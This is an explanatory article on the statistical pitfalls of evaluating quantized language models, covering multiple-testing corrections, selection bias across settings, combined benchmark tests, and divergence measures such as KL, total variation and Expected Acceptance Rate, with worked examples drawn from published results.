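LLM.int8() (Dettmers et al., 2022) gives a specific reason why small models can't stand in for large ones. It reports that extreme activations in a few dimensions spread to every layer once models reached about 6.7 billion parameters. Ordinary 8-bit rounding then began to fail, because these outliers make its steps coarser.

Later work doesn't support using 6.7 billion parameters as a general dividing line. *μnit Scaling* (2025) found outliers in models with 1, 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters under the standard training recipe. Under a modified recipe, the inputs to the models' main blocks had none. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) found strong outliers in a model with only 12 layers. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are and equals 3 for a normal distribution, rose from 9 at the model's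 input to 271 in its last layer. Neither result directly contradicts the 2022 finding, which was about outliers spreading to every layer, but they show that a model below the threshold can have outliers.

Training seems to matter as well as size, though the exact cause is still unclear, and *μnit Scaling* did not identify the mechanism. *S2D* (2026) found that outliers grew with the scale and length of training across three successive image-processing models, but the models also differed in other ways.

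Outliers matter mainly to methods that round activations. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) found that weights are generally easier to quantize than activations and probably contain no substantial outliers. This may help explain why larger models can be either more or less sensitive to quantization. Lee and colleagues also tested SmoothQuant, which evens out activation outliers and then rounds weights and activations to 8 bits. The 1B model lost 0.35 points on the first set of benchmarks, and the 405B model lost 2.44. On MMLU-Pro, the 405B model fell from 60.0 to 18.2. FP8 also rounds activations but caused no such drop, so the cause may be the format or the software. Either way, a test on the 1B model would not have predicted the drop.

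### The number of models is a sample size

Testing more items makes a result more certain only for the model tested. In Singh and colleagues' test, Granite-4.0-H-1B lost 179 correct definitions and gained 21 after rounding to about 2.6 bits, for a p-value of about 10⁻²⁸. That is overwhelming evidence of an effect in this quantized model, but the 3B model in the same family lost only 8% of its correct definitions. Singh and colleagues found different outcomes even for two quantized copies of the same model from different providers.

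Let μ be the average effect of a quantization method over all models of some kind, and τ the standard deviation of the true effect from one model to another. If you test M models on N items each, the standard error of the average effect is

SE = √( (τ² + flip rate/N) / M )

Adding items shrinks only the second term. With τ = 1.5 points and a flip rate of 10%, the result is:

| Models | Items per model | Standard error (points) |
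|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.6 |

(The formula assumes that the sampling errors are independent between models. If some items are sensitive to rounding in every model, the real standard error is larger.)

Abbas and colleagues tested eight models on the same 2,000 HaluEval items. After 4-bit rounding, the models' scores changed by −8.8 to +9.7 points, with an average of +0.1, and six of the eight changes were individually significant. Pooling all 16,000 answers as though they came from one model hides this variation and makes 4-bit rounding look harmless, with a 95% interval of −0.3 to +0.6 for the average change. Treating the eight changes as the sample widens the interval to −4.9 to +5.2, and even that is too narrow because five of the models come from two families.

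Zhuang and colleagues identify the same problem in their own data. Their two 7B models lost between 0.4 and 0.8 points on all four benchmarks. A sign test that treats these as eight independent results gives p = 0.0039, but the four results for each model share the same weights. The two models' average losses are 0.70 and 0.55 points. With only two values, a 95% interval for the mean extends 12.7 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96, so it runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 0.3.

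*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) applies this principle on a larger scale, to 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models from six families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Copies of one model tested on the same set of texts share that model's close calls, so Felicio treats the 54 combinations of model and text set as the independent units and computes intervals across them or across models. When Felicio tested predictions on three new models, a ratio that had stayed close to 1 in the original models fell to 0.91 for one of the new models on computer code. Testing more copies of the original 19 could not have revealed this failure.

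### Models as fixed or random effects

A regression can handle items and models together. For item i and model j,

log-odds of a right answer = a + itemᵢ + modelⱼ + Q × (b + c × sizeⱼ + slopeⱼ)

where Q is 1 for the quantized version and 0 for the baseline, and size is usually on a logarithmic scale, centered on its average. The coefficient b is the effect of quantization at average size, c measures how the effect changes with size, and slopeⱼ is the amount by which model j departs from that trend.

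The analyst has to decide whether to treat the models as fixed or random effects. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats the questions as a random sample and the models as fixed. This suits someone choosing among the models tested, but the result doesn't extend to other models. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) treats models as a random sample and estimates the effect of size separately. *DEPART* (2026), a study of seven models in 54 languages, also lets the effect of one variable vary by model, as slopeⱼ does here.

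A claim about a quantization method needs random slopes and enough models to estimate how much those slopes vary. If each family contributes only one model, the effects of size and family are easily confused. Comparing several sizes within a family helps separate size from architecture and training data, but only comparing several families can show whether the size trend is specific to one developer's recipe.

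### Which conclusions are legitimate

If a test has enough items and the small model scores well above chance, the results fully support a conclusion about the quantized copy tested. Someone who plans to run a quantized 1B model on a phone can test that copy and does not need evidence from a 70B model.

One model can also be enough to refute a general claim. Llama-3.2-1B lost 15 points on GSM8K under 4-bit AWQ, which shows that the method is not always harmless, though a single success couldn't show that it is always safe.

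Small models are useful for finding software bugs and for choosing which methods to test on larger models. If one method beats another in every model family tested, that is a good reason to try it at scale. A two-sided sign test can't reach p < 0.05 with fewer than six independent models, even if they all agree, for the same reason that McNemar's test needs at least six flips.

Predictions about larger models need evidence from larger models. If 4-bit weights do no harm at 1B, current evidence suggests that serious harm at 70B is less likely, but the 405B model's drop on IFEval shows that it is still possible. For methods that round activations, even that expectation is doubtful. Zhuang and colleagues advise against generalizing from one or two models per size. A paper with only that many can name them and report that "4-bit rounding lowered the scores of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B by about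 0.6 points on these items", without extending the claim to 7B models in general.

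## Testing many benchmarks and many settings

Testing more models, bit-widths and benchmarks makes a conclusion more general, but it also gives chance more opportunities to produce a striking result. Suppose a paper quantizes four models and tests each on five benchmarks. Even if quantization did no harm at all, each of the 20 tests would have a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

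1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

and the probability of two or more is 26%. A reader who goes straight to the largest difference in the table is looking at the most extreme of 20 random draws.

Tests that share models or items are not independent, which usually lowers the risk of at least one false alarm somewhat. Comparing four models in pairs takes six tests, and six independent tests would give at least one false alarm 26% of the time. In a simulation, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* found a rate of about 19%.

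Abbas and colleagues measured 80 changes in calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) after quantization, and compared the number of apparent effects with the number expected by chance. Eleven changes had 95% intervals that excluded zero, and chance alone would produce about four. Some of the 11 are probably real, but we can't tell which ones from the count, and the changes had no consistent direction.

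### The Bonferroni and Holm corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, m. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent, because that chance can't exceed the sum of the m individual chances, each of which is at most 0.05/m.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee and detects at least as many effects. You sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, gives the general rule. The k-th smallest p-value has to satisfy

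p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 / (m − k + 1)

and at the first failure you stop and treat all the remaining results as not significant.

The 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B that Kübler and colleagues tested shows the difference. The p-values below are one-sided and calculated from their published counts.

| Benchmark | Losses | Gains | p | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 573 | 371 | below 0.000001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
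| MMLU-Pro | 712 | 532 | below 0.000001 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 |
| IFEval | 50 | 29 | 0.0119 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 |
| BBH | 395 | 370 | 0.19 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 |
| GPQA | 49 | 42 | 0.26 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
| MuSR | 37 | 34 | 0.41 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 |

The loss on IFEval, 3.9 points, is significant under Holm's method but not under Bonferroni's. Holm's method stops at BBH.

Both corrections make real losses harder to detect. At a flip rate of 10%, the Bonferroni limit for 20 tests raises the minimum detectable difference on the full LAMBADA test from 1.2 to 1.7 points. This can benefit researchers who hope to find no loss, since every irrelevant benchmark they add makes the limit stricter.

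Equivalence claims need no correction for multiple testing if the model has to pass on every benchmark. The claim is false only if the true difference exceeds the margin on at least one benchmark, and the model would pass on that benchmark at most 5% of the time. But a model with an 80% chance of passing on each of six independent benchmarks has only a 26% chance of passing on all six.

### Which tests to count

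The number m should include every comparison the researchers made, even those they didn't highlight. Deciding which comparisons belong in the same family is partly a matter of judgment. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a benchmark for sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user), reports a result with p = 0.0059. This result is significant under Holm's method when the family contains only the paper's main hypotheses, where its limit is 0.0167, but not when the family contains every contrast in the paper. The paper uses the narrower family because the wider one includes checks it never presents as headline results. That argument is reasonable, but it is more convincing when the family is chosen before the p-values are known.

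*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) fixed the families of comparisons beforehand. It made 40 comparisons between five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, and called a gap unresolved if the benchmark had too few items to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. Eleven of the 40 gaps were unresolved. A Bonferroni correction roughly doubled the number of items needed and raised the count to 14. All seven gaps of 2 points or less were unresolved even before the correction. Gaps of that size between a quantized model and its baseline are easier to resolve because fewer items flip between correct and incorrect.

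Kotawala also tried the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results rather than the chance of any false alarm. It is less strict, and no gap above 5 points lost significance under it. It suits a first screening of many quantized models, when a second test will follow.

### Choosing the best of several settings

Quantization methods have settings, such as the size of the groups of weights that share a step. Suppose a researcher tries ten equally good settings on LAMBADA, and the scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.44 points, the standard error of a comparison on the full test set at a flip rate of 10%. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring setting will appear about 0.7 points better than the average one.

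| Settings tried | Best score above the average (points) | Chance that one looks significantly better than an equally good baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.68 | 22% |
| 20 | 0.82 | 40% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 72% |

The last column counts gains beyond 1.96 standard errors. Real settings share items and often a baseline, so their errors are partly correlated, and the shared part doesn't affect how the settings rank. If the correlation between errors is 0.5, the advantage of the best of ten settings falls from 0.68 to 0.48 points.

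The remedy is to choose the setting on one set of items and report its score on another. A researcher could try all ten settings on LAMBADA's development passages, then run only the winner on the test passages. Good luck on the development passages doesn't carry over to the test passages, so the test score has no upward bias, though the chosen setting may not be the best of the ten.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured the bias this way on 14 public benchmarks. They randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. The error in the top model's score averaged 2.38 points, compared with 1.23 for the model in fifth place. The errors are large partly because halving a benchmark increases the noise, and two of the benchmarks had only 50 tasks to begin with.

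When there are no fresh items, the method estimates the bias by resampling. It repeatedly draws a smaller set of tasks from the benchmark, finds the winner on each draw, and calculates how far that winner's score on the draw exceeds its score on the full benchmark. It then scales the average excess down to the full number of tasks. In the split-half test, this reduced the average error from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

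On SWE-bench Verified, which has 173 entries, the correction lowers the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. Versions of one quantized model resemble each other more than rival leaderboard entries do, so choosing among them probably introduces less bias.

### A parameter sweep that looks like selection

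Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Aware Regularized Quantization Calibration for Large Language Models*, propose a penalty, with strength λ, for moving the quantized weights away from the original ones. They quantized LLaMA-2-7B to 4 bits with ten values of λ from 0.1 to 1.0 and published the average accuracy on eight zero-shot benchmarks for each. In one version of the method, the averages range from 56.36 to 57.39. The highest, at λ = 0.2, is 0.6 points above the mean of the ten and is also above the 16-bit original's 57.13. The paper's main results list the same 57.39.

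Choosing λ did not inflate the published scores. The paper's appendix says that λ was chosen by perplexity on a held-out part of the calibration data, which contains none of the benchmark items. This is consistent with the main results for a simpler version of the method, which match the row for λ = 0.2, with an average of 56.94, although λ = 0.5 would have given a higher average of 56.99.

The paper still allows another kind of selection, because it reports four versions of the method and the best one differs from model to model. A reader who picks the best version for each model from the table of benchmark scores reintroduces selection bias.

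### Three ways to combine benchmarks

An evaluator can combine the six tests into one instead of correcting each of them. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to do this. Each tests the null hypothesis that quantization has not changed the accuracy on any benchmark, and needs only the losses b and gains c on each one.

The pooled test adds up the losses and the gains separately across all benchmarks and applies the one-sided exact test to the two totals. Every item has the same weight, so the result doesn't depend on how the items are divided into benchmarks. But a large benchmark with no loss can hide a loss on a small one.

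The largest-drop test looks for damage confined to one benchmark. It calculates

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

for each benchmark and keeps the largest value. A computer then replaces every flip with a fair coin toss, finds the largest z across the benchmarks, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of simulations in which the largest z is at least as high as the observed one. Since each simulation also picks the most extreme benchmark, the p-value already allows for that choice.

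Fisher's method, which dates from 1932, combines the separate one-sided p-values of the T benchmarks:

X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

Small p-values make X large. If there is no loss anywhere, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom, whose mean is 2T. Several weak signs of a loss can add up to a significant result even if none is significant alone. The method requires the benchmarks to be independent.

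Kübler and colleagues compared the three tests in simulations with 1 to 20 benchmarks of 500 to 10,000 items each, a flip rate of 10% and 1,000 repetitions. When there was no true loss, each test gave a false alarm in at most about 5% of cases. The pooled test was best at detecting a loss spread evenly over all benchmarks, and the largest-drop test was best at detecting a loss on just one. Fisher's method ranked between them in both cases.

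The table shows how much the choice matters. It uses a normal approximation to estimate the chance of detecting each kind of loss with 20 benchmarks of 5,250 items, the average size in the simulations.

| True loss | Pooled test | Largest-drop test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points on every benchmark | 99% | 46% |
| 1.6 points on one benchmark, none elsewhere | 20% | 82% |

### When the three tests disagree

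For Llama-3.1-8B with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations (W8A16), the pooled test gives a p-value of 0.21, but the largest-drop test gives 0.014 and Fisher's method gives 0.013. The last three columns of the table below are calculated from the published counts.

| Benchmark | Items | Losses | Gains | Loss (points) | Standard error (points) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 1,192 | 17 | 4 | 1.09 | 0.38 | 0.004 |
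| MuSR | 756 | 10 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.046 |
| IFEval | 541 | 30 | 26 | 0.74 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 303 | 270 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.091 |
| BBH | 5,761 | 79 | 83 | −0.07 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 138 | 163 | −0.21 | 0.14 | 0.93 |

Losses exceed gains by only 28 across 1,126 flips, so the pooled result is not unusual. The largest-drop test uses GPQA, where z is 13/√21, or 2.84. For Fisher's method, X is 25.3, about twice the 12 expected by chance, and GPQA contributes 11.3 of it.

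There are two reasons to doubt that W8A16 damaged the model's performance on GPQA. With 4-bit weights, which are rounded much more coarsely, the same model had a net loss of only 7 items, compared with 13 for W8A16. The 1,192 items also include repeated questions, because they come from three versions of GPQA with 546, 448 and 198 questions, and each smaller version is a subset of the larger ones. One question can therefore count up to three times, which violates the assumption that the items are independent. If each flipped question counted twice on average, the evidence would be closer to 8 losses and 2 gains, and the p-value would be 0.055.

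W8A16 is also one of twelve quantized versions in the paper. Its Fisher p-value of 0.013 is the sixth smallest of the twelve. Holm's method sets the limit for that rank at 0.0071, so the result is not significant after the correction. The most sensible next step would be to test W8A16 on new science questions.

### Flagging a model if any test rejects

Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. This catches both widespread and isolated losses, but it raises the false-alarm rate, to as much as 15% by the Bonferroni argument. The rate was usually lower in their simulations, because the three tests use the same flips and their false alarms tend to coincide.

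An evaluator who wants to keep the overall false positive rate at 5% across the three tests can use a p-value limit of 0.0167 for each. W8A16 would still count as worse than its baseline under this limit, before any correction for the twelve versions. Llama-3.3-70B with an FP8 key-value cache would not, since its p-values are 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. An evaluator who instead chooses one test in advance, based on the kind of damage that seems most likely, can use the full 5% limit for that test.

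### Averages over benchmarks

Many papers summarize their results in an unweighted average, which gives a small benchmark as much influence as a large one. In Zhao and colleagues' results, one 4-bit version of Qwen3-MoE-30B beats its 16-bit baseline by 1.00 point on average over eight benchmarks. HumanEval accounts for 0.99 points of that, because the quantized model solved 13 more of its 164 problems than the baseline did. The gains and losses on the other seven benchmarks nearly canceled. Their 4-bit LLaMA-2-7B also beats its baseline on average, by 0.26 points, but it falls 0.22 points behind when HumanEval is excluded.

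If the benchmarks have no items in common, the standard error of the average difference over T benchmarks is

SE(average) = √( SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_T² ) / T

where the standard error for each benchmark is √(b + c)/N, as before. For W8A16, the unweighted average loss is 0.52 points with a standard error of 0.27, compared with 0.11 and 0.13 for the pooled loss. IFEval has 2% of the items but contributes 74% of the variance of the unweighted average, because each of its items weighs 22 times as much as an item from MMLU-Pro.

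Both averages are valid. Almost half the questions in the pooled average come from MMLU-Pro, while the unweighted average gives six abilities equal weight. Someone who cares about following instructions as much as about exam knowledge may prefer the unweighted average and accept its larger error. But researchers should choose the weights before seeing the scores, since the measured loss here is a tenth of a point or half a point depending on the weights.

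## Measures based on token probabilities

The tests described so far use only whether each answer is right or wrong, so they can't detect when a model becomes less sure of a word it still gets right. Token probabilities can show such changes, but harmless changes are easy to mistake for damage.

### One passage under five measures

Suppose only three words could fill the gap in the "camera" passage, and a baseline and two quantized copies give them these probabilities:

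| | camera (right) | picture | phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Copy A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Copy B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

All three models answer "camera", so they have the same accuracy. The simplest alternative measure is the log-probability of the target word, which is ln 0.60 = −0.51 for the baseline.

Perplexity summarizes the log-probabilities of a whole text. For T tokens, with q(xₜ) the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next,

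perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ ln q(xₜ) )

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens.

Two other measures compare the quantized model's probabilities q with the baseline's probabilities p over the whole vocabulary. They are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the total variation distance (TV):

KL = Σ p(v) ln( p(v)/q(v) )

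TV = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

For copy A, KL is 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.50) + 0.30 × ln 1 + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.20), or 0.040. TV is half of 0.10 + 0 + 0.10, or 0.10. For a whole text, each is the average over its tokens.

| Measure | Baseline | Copy A | Copy B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right | right | right | Does the change matter for this task? |
| Log-probability of "camera" | −0.51 | −0.69 | −0.36 | Did the model get worse at predicting the right word? |
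| Perplexity | 1.67 | 2.00 | 1.43 | Did it get worse at predicting a text? |
| KL from the baseline | 0 | 0.040 | 0.029 | Did the model change? |
| TV from the baseline | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Did the model change? |

Copy A got worse and copy B got better, but both have the same TV from the baseline. KL and TV can be computed on any text because they don't use right answers, but for the same reason they don't show whether a change is an improvement or a loss. Dutta and colleagues call them distance metrics, as opposed to capability metrics such as accuracy and perplexity. They also note that perplexity can hide changes, because higher probabilities for some tokens offset lower ones for others.

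If the next token followed the baseline model's probabilities, KL divergence would equal the average drop in the correct token's log-probability after quantization.

### Testing a paired change in log-probability

For each passage i, subtract the baseline's log-probability of the target word from the quantized model's, and call the result dᵢ. With d̄ as the average over N passages and s as the standard deviation of the dᵢ,

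SE = s / √N

and the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors applies.

Suppose that on 1,000 passages a quantized model has 17 losses and 13 gains. McNemar's test gives p = 0.58. Suppose also that the log-probability of the target word falls by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across passages. The standard error is then 0.0063, so the fall is 3.2 standard errors and the p-value is about 0.002. The second test is more sensitive because it uses all 1,000 passages, while McNemar's test uses only the 30 losses and gains.

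Each passage's margin is the target word's log-probability minus that of the most probable other word. In an idealized case, rounding shifts this margin by a normally distributed amount, with the same small average loss on every passage, and margins near zero are evenly spread. A paired test on the margins then needs fewer passages than McNemar's test by a factor of 2/(π × flip rate), which is about 13 at a flip rate of 5%. Real shifts have longer tails, which makes the advantage smaller.

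Those tails are also the main weakness of a test on log-probabilities. If the probability of a target word falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, both models probably get the passage wrong, but the log-probability falls by 4.6. This one passage counts as much as 230 passages with a fall of 0.02 each, so the median change and the change in plain probability are also worth checking.

### The divergence tool in llama.cpp

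Many people run quantized models with the free program llama.cpp, which includes a tool for these measures. llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, the tool's documentation, describes two steps. The user first runs the 16-bit model on a text, usually the test set of WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles), and saves its probabilities for every token. The user then runs the quantized model on the same text, and the tool compares the two. These are some of the published results for Llama 3 8B, with the standard errors that the tool prints:

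| Version | Perplexity | Paired difference in perplexity | Mean KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 6.233 ± 0.038 | 0.0015 ± 0.0008 | 0.0006 |
| q8_0 (about 8 bits) | 6.234 ± 0.038 | 0.0027 ± 0.0010 | 0.0014 |
| q6_K (about 6 bits) | 6.253 ± 0.038 | 0.0217 ± 0.0019 | 0.0055 |
| q4_K_M (about 4 bits) | 6.407 ± 0.039 | 0.1755 ± 0.0046 | 0.0313 |

The difference in perplexity between the 6-bit and 16-bit versions is 0.4 standard errors when their separate perplexities are compared, but the paired difference is almost 12 standard errors.

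The first row is a null control that compares the baseline with its own saved probabilities, which the tool compresses to keep the file small. The difference is not quite zero, and it accounts for more than half of the 8-bit version's apparent loss.

The tool also lists percentiles of the change in the correct token's probability. According to the documentation, symmetric percentiles mean that quantization essentially just adds noise, while larger losses than gains mean that the model is getting worse. At 8 bits, the worst 1% of tokens lost at least 3.7 percentage points and the best 1% gained at least 3.5, which is nearly symmetric. At 4 bits, the figures were 19.6 and 12.1 points.

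However, the standard errors that llama.cpp prints are too small. Its source file *perplexity.cpp* divides the standard deviation over all *n* scored tokens by √(*n* − 1), which is correct only if the tokens are independent. Neighboring tokens share a topic, a style and often the same names, so rounding tends to help or hurt them together.

By default, the tool cuts the text into chunks of 512 tokens and scores 255 tokens in each. The formula for grouped items applies, with each chunk as a group. If the changes within a chunk had a correlation of only 0.01, the true standard error would be √(1 + 254 × 0.01) ≈ 1.9 times the printed one. The 8-bit version's difference would then be 1.4 standard errors instead of 2.6, while the 6-bit version's would still be about 6.

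The remedy is to average the changes within each passage or chunk first, and then calculate the standard error from those averages:

SE = (standard deviation of the chunk averages) / √(number of chunks)

The same applies to KL and TV. If chunks from one article are alike, the article is the better unit. A LAMBADA passage has only one target word, so the formula for dᵢ already treats each passage as a unit.

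Measurements of very small divergences also depend on the software. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tested PyTorch's standard KL function on quantized versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For two 8-bit versions, the function understated the mean KL by 19.0% and 4.4% and returned impossible negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of the tokens.

### The Expected Acceptance Rate

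Whether a KL of 0.03 is large depends on what is being compared. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) gives the example of 0.1 bits per byte of text, which is a substantial change between successive checkpoints of one training run but a minor difference between models of different types.

Helcig and colleagues, who also proposed the task-lossless standard based on benchmark scores, therefore prefer a measure that reads as a percentage. The Expected Acceptance Rate (EAR) is the probability that two models share, averaged over N token positions:

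EAR = (1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ min( pᵢ(v), qᵢ(v) )

For copy A, this is 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.90, and in general it equals 1 minus the mean TV. If each model samples a token from its own distribution, and the two draws are linked so that they agree as often as possible, the models pick the same token 90% of the time. The name comes from speculative decoding, where this is the probability that the full model accepts a token proposed by the draft model. Helcig and colleagues sum over only the baseline's ten most probable tokens.

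Helcig and colleagues call a quantized model distribution-lossless if its EAR is at least 0.99. This threshold is a convention, and for some models they searched for settings with a target as low as 0.985. Even at 0.99, long answers can often differ. If each token has a 99% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, two 100-token answers would be identical only 37% of the time.

The distribution-lossless standard is stricter than benchmark accuracy requires. Two 4-bit versions of Llama-3.3-70B had EARs of only 0.954 and 0.962, but kept 99.9% and 99.5% of the original's average score. For this model, meeting the distribution-lossless standard took 6.55 bits per weight, while meeting the task-lossless standard took 3.59.

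A high EAR doesn't guarantee that a quantized model will match the baseline on every benchmark either. A 5.70-bit version of Qwen3-8B with an EAR of 0.99 scored 68.95 on MMLU with written reasoning, against the baseline's 71.23. A 4.72-bit version, chosen for its benchmark scores, got 71.86. The paper doesn't explain why the 4.72-bit version scored higher.

### Why changed tokens track total variation

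TV also predicts how often the model's most probable token changes. Felicio measured both in the 802 compressed or altered model copies mentioned earlier. Each copy processed the same text as its baseline, so each token had the same context in both models. Felicio's "flip rate" is the share of positions where the most probable token changes, whether or not either token is right, so it differs from a benchmark's flip rate.

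This rate was close to the mean TV. The median ratio was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. If the mean TV is 0.04, about 4% of first choices change.

A small rounding error can change the model's first choice only where the top two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens at each position, and the margins between their log-probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Suppose also that rounding moves every margin by 0.1, up or down with equal probability. The first choice can change only if the margin is below 0.1, as it is at 1% of positions, and the shift is downward. So 0.5% of the first choices change.

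The same shift changes the two probabilities by 0.025 at an exact tie, and by less as the margin grows. Averaged over all margins, the change is also 0.5%. The two figures agree for any small shift because both are proportional to the size of the shift and to the share of near-ties.

Real text differs from this case because small margins are more common than large ones, which raises the ratio, and because tokens outside the top two also gain or lose probability, which lowers it. These two effects largely cancel. The typical ratio was 1.00 on mathematics problems and 1.21 on ordinary text.

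The near-equality is therefore an observed regularity, not a law. Felicio proves only a much looser upper limit on the number of changes, and the copies typically had 16% as many changes as that limit allows. The explanation also assumes that compression shifts the scores much as random noise would. This assumption holds less well when whole layers are removed, and it can fail in other cases too, as the ratio of 0.91 for one new model on computer code shows.

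KL is harder to convert into a number of changed tokens. For one model and one text, the number of changed tokens grows roughly with the square root of KL, but the conversion factor varies about fourfold between models and texts because KL is averaged over tokens before the square root is taken. Suppose every token in one text has a KL of 0.01, while in another text one token in 100 has a KL of 1 and the rest have a KL of 0. Both texts have a mean KL of 0.01, but the average square root is 0.1 in the first and 0.01 in the second.

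This matters when comparing figures from different papers. Felicio looked at pairs of copies whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. When the two copies came from different models and texts, the copy with the lower KL had more changed tokens in 10.8% of pairs, and the copy with the lower TV had more in 1.3%. Within one model and one text, both measures almost always gave the right order.

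### A changed distribution need not be a worse one

Felicio also gives an extreme example of how poorly these measures can predict accuracy. Two versions of Gemma-3-4B, both made by pruning (setting some of the weights to zero), had the same KL from the original on GSM8K, 0.10, and nearly the same rate of changed tokens. Yet one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

KL and TV treat all positions alike, although some token changes affect the outcome more than others. In an earlier experiment that Kaplan describes, Qwen2.5-7B produced digits and punctuation marks with almost equal confidence (0.999 and 0.989). Replacing one with a plausible alternative changed the judged outcome for 23.3% of digits but only 3.3% of punctuation marks.

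Kaplan's main experiment shows the same mismatch across whole subjects. The 3-bit version of this model had an EAR of 0.84 on English prose and agreed with the original more often on the hardest mathematics and programming problems. Yet its rating fell less on prose, by 0.46 points compared with 1.11 on the problems. In prose, a different word is often just as good. Across individual responses, the rank correlation between EAR and the change in rating was 0.19 for this model and 0.25 for Llama-3.1-8B. The 4-bit version of Qwen had an EAR of about 0.95, and its responses were equivalent to the original's within 0.3 rating points.

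Perplexity can also mislead when someone uses it to grade text that a model wrote itself. In a pilot for the same study, a response that had degenerated into a loop had a perplexity of 1.151, lower than the 1.239 of the normal response it replaced, because repetition is easy to predict. Using a fixed text such as WikiText-2 or a LAMBADA passage prevents this, because the model doesn't generate the text being scored.

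### Whether divergence can rank models close to the baseline

Measuring KL takes little compute, so people who publish or download quantized models often use it to choose among them. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested this practice on 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, using benchmarks for coding, mathematics, tool use and following instructions. The table shows the rank correlation between KL and the average benchmark score, which should be strongly negative if KL is a useful measure.

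| Versions | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| Close to the baseline | 0.00 (−0.53 to +0.54) | −0.24 (−0.63 to +0.33) |
| Damaged | −0.80 | −0.94 |

KL divergence separated damaged versions from good ones but did not detectably rank the good ones. Thirteen variants of the measurement, including perplexity and the share of unchanged first choices, had the same limitation.

The explanation lies in the two-by-two table of gains and losses. With f for the share of flips that are gains,

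change in accuracy = flip rate × (2f − 1)

Among the versions close to the baseline, KL had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of flips (b + c) for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. Its correlation with f was weaker (−0.14 and −0.41). KL therefore predicts the number of flips better than it predicts how they divide between b and c.

The correlation of 0.00 is uncertain because the groups contain only 17 and 16 versions. Nikolić and colleagues stress that the intervals are wide and don't establish a true correlation of zero. They also defined "close to the baseline" as having a KL below a threshold under which the correlation was not significant, which makes the finding partly circular. When they instead included all versions with at least 99% of the baseline's score, the correlations were −0.07 and −0.23, but selecting versions with similar scores also weakens any correlation with those scores.

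Benchmark noise could also hide a real relation. The 17 Qwen scores have a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. If half of that variance were noise, even a perfect measure of quality could reach a correlation of only about 0.7 with the scores. All four researchers work at ByteShape, a company with two versions in this group. Without those two, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about −0.28, which could still easily occur by chance.

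Helcig and colleagues seem to find the opposite. When the loss is small, they report, accuracy falls almost in a straight line as KL rises:

quantized score / original score ≈ 1 − α × KL

They use this to find how far they can compress a model. One 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B had a KL of 0.0172 and kept 97.94% of the original's score, which gives an α of 1.2. By this rule, keeping 99% requires a KL of at most 0.0083. They acknowledge that the rule holds only for mild compression. It predicts that a 3-bit version with a KL of 0.0510 would keep 93.9%, but that version kept 96.0%.

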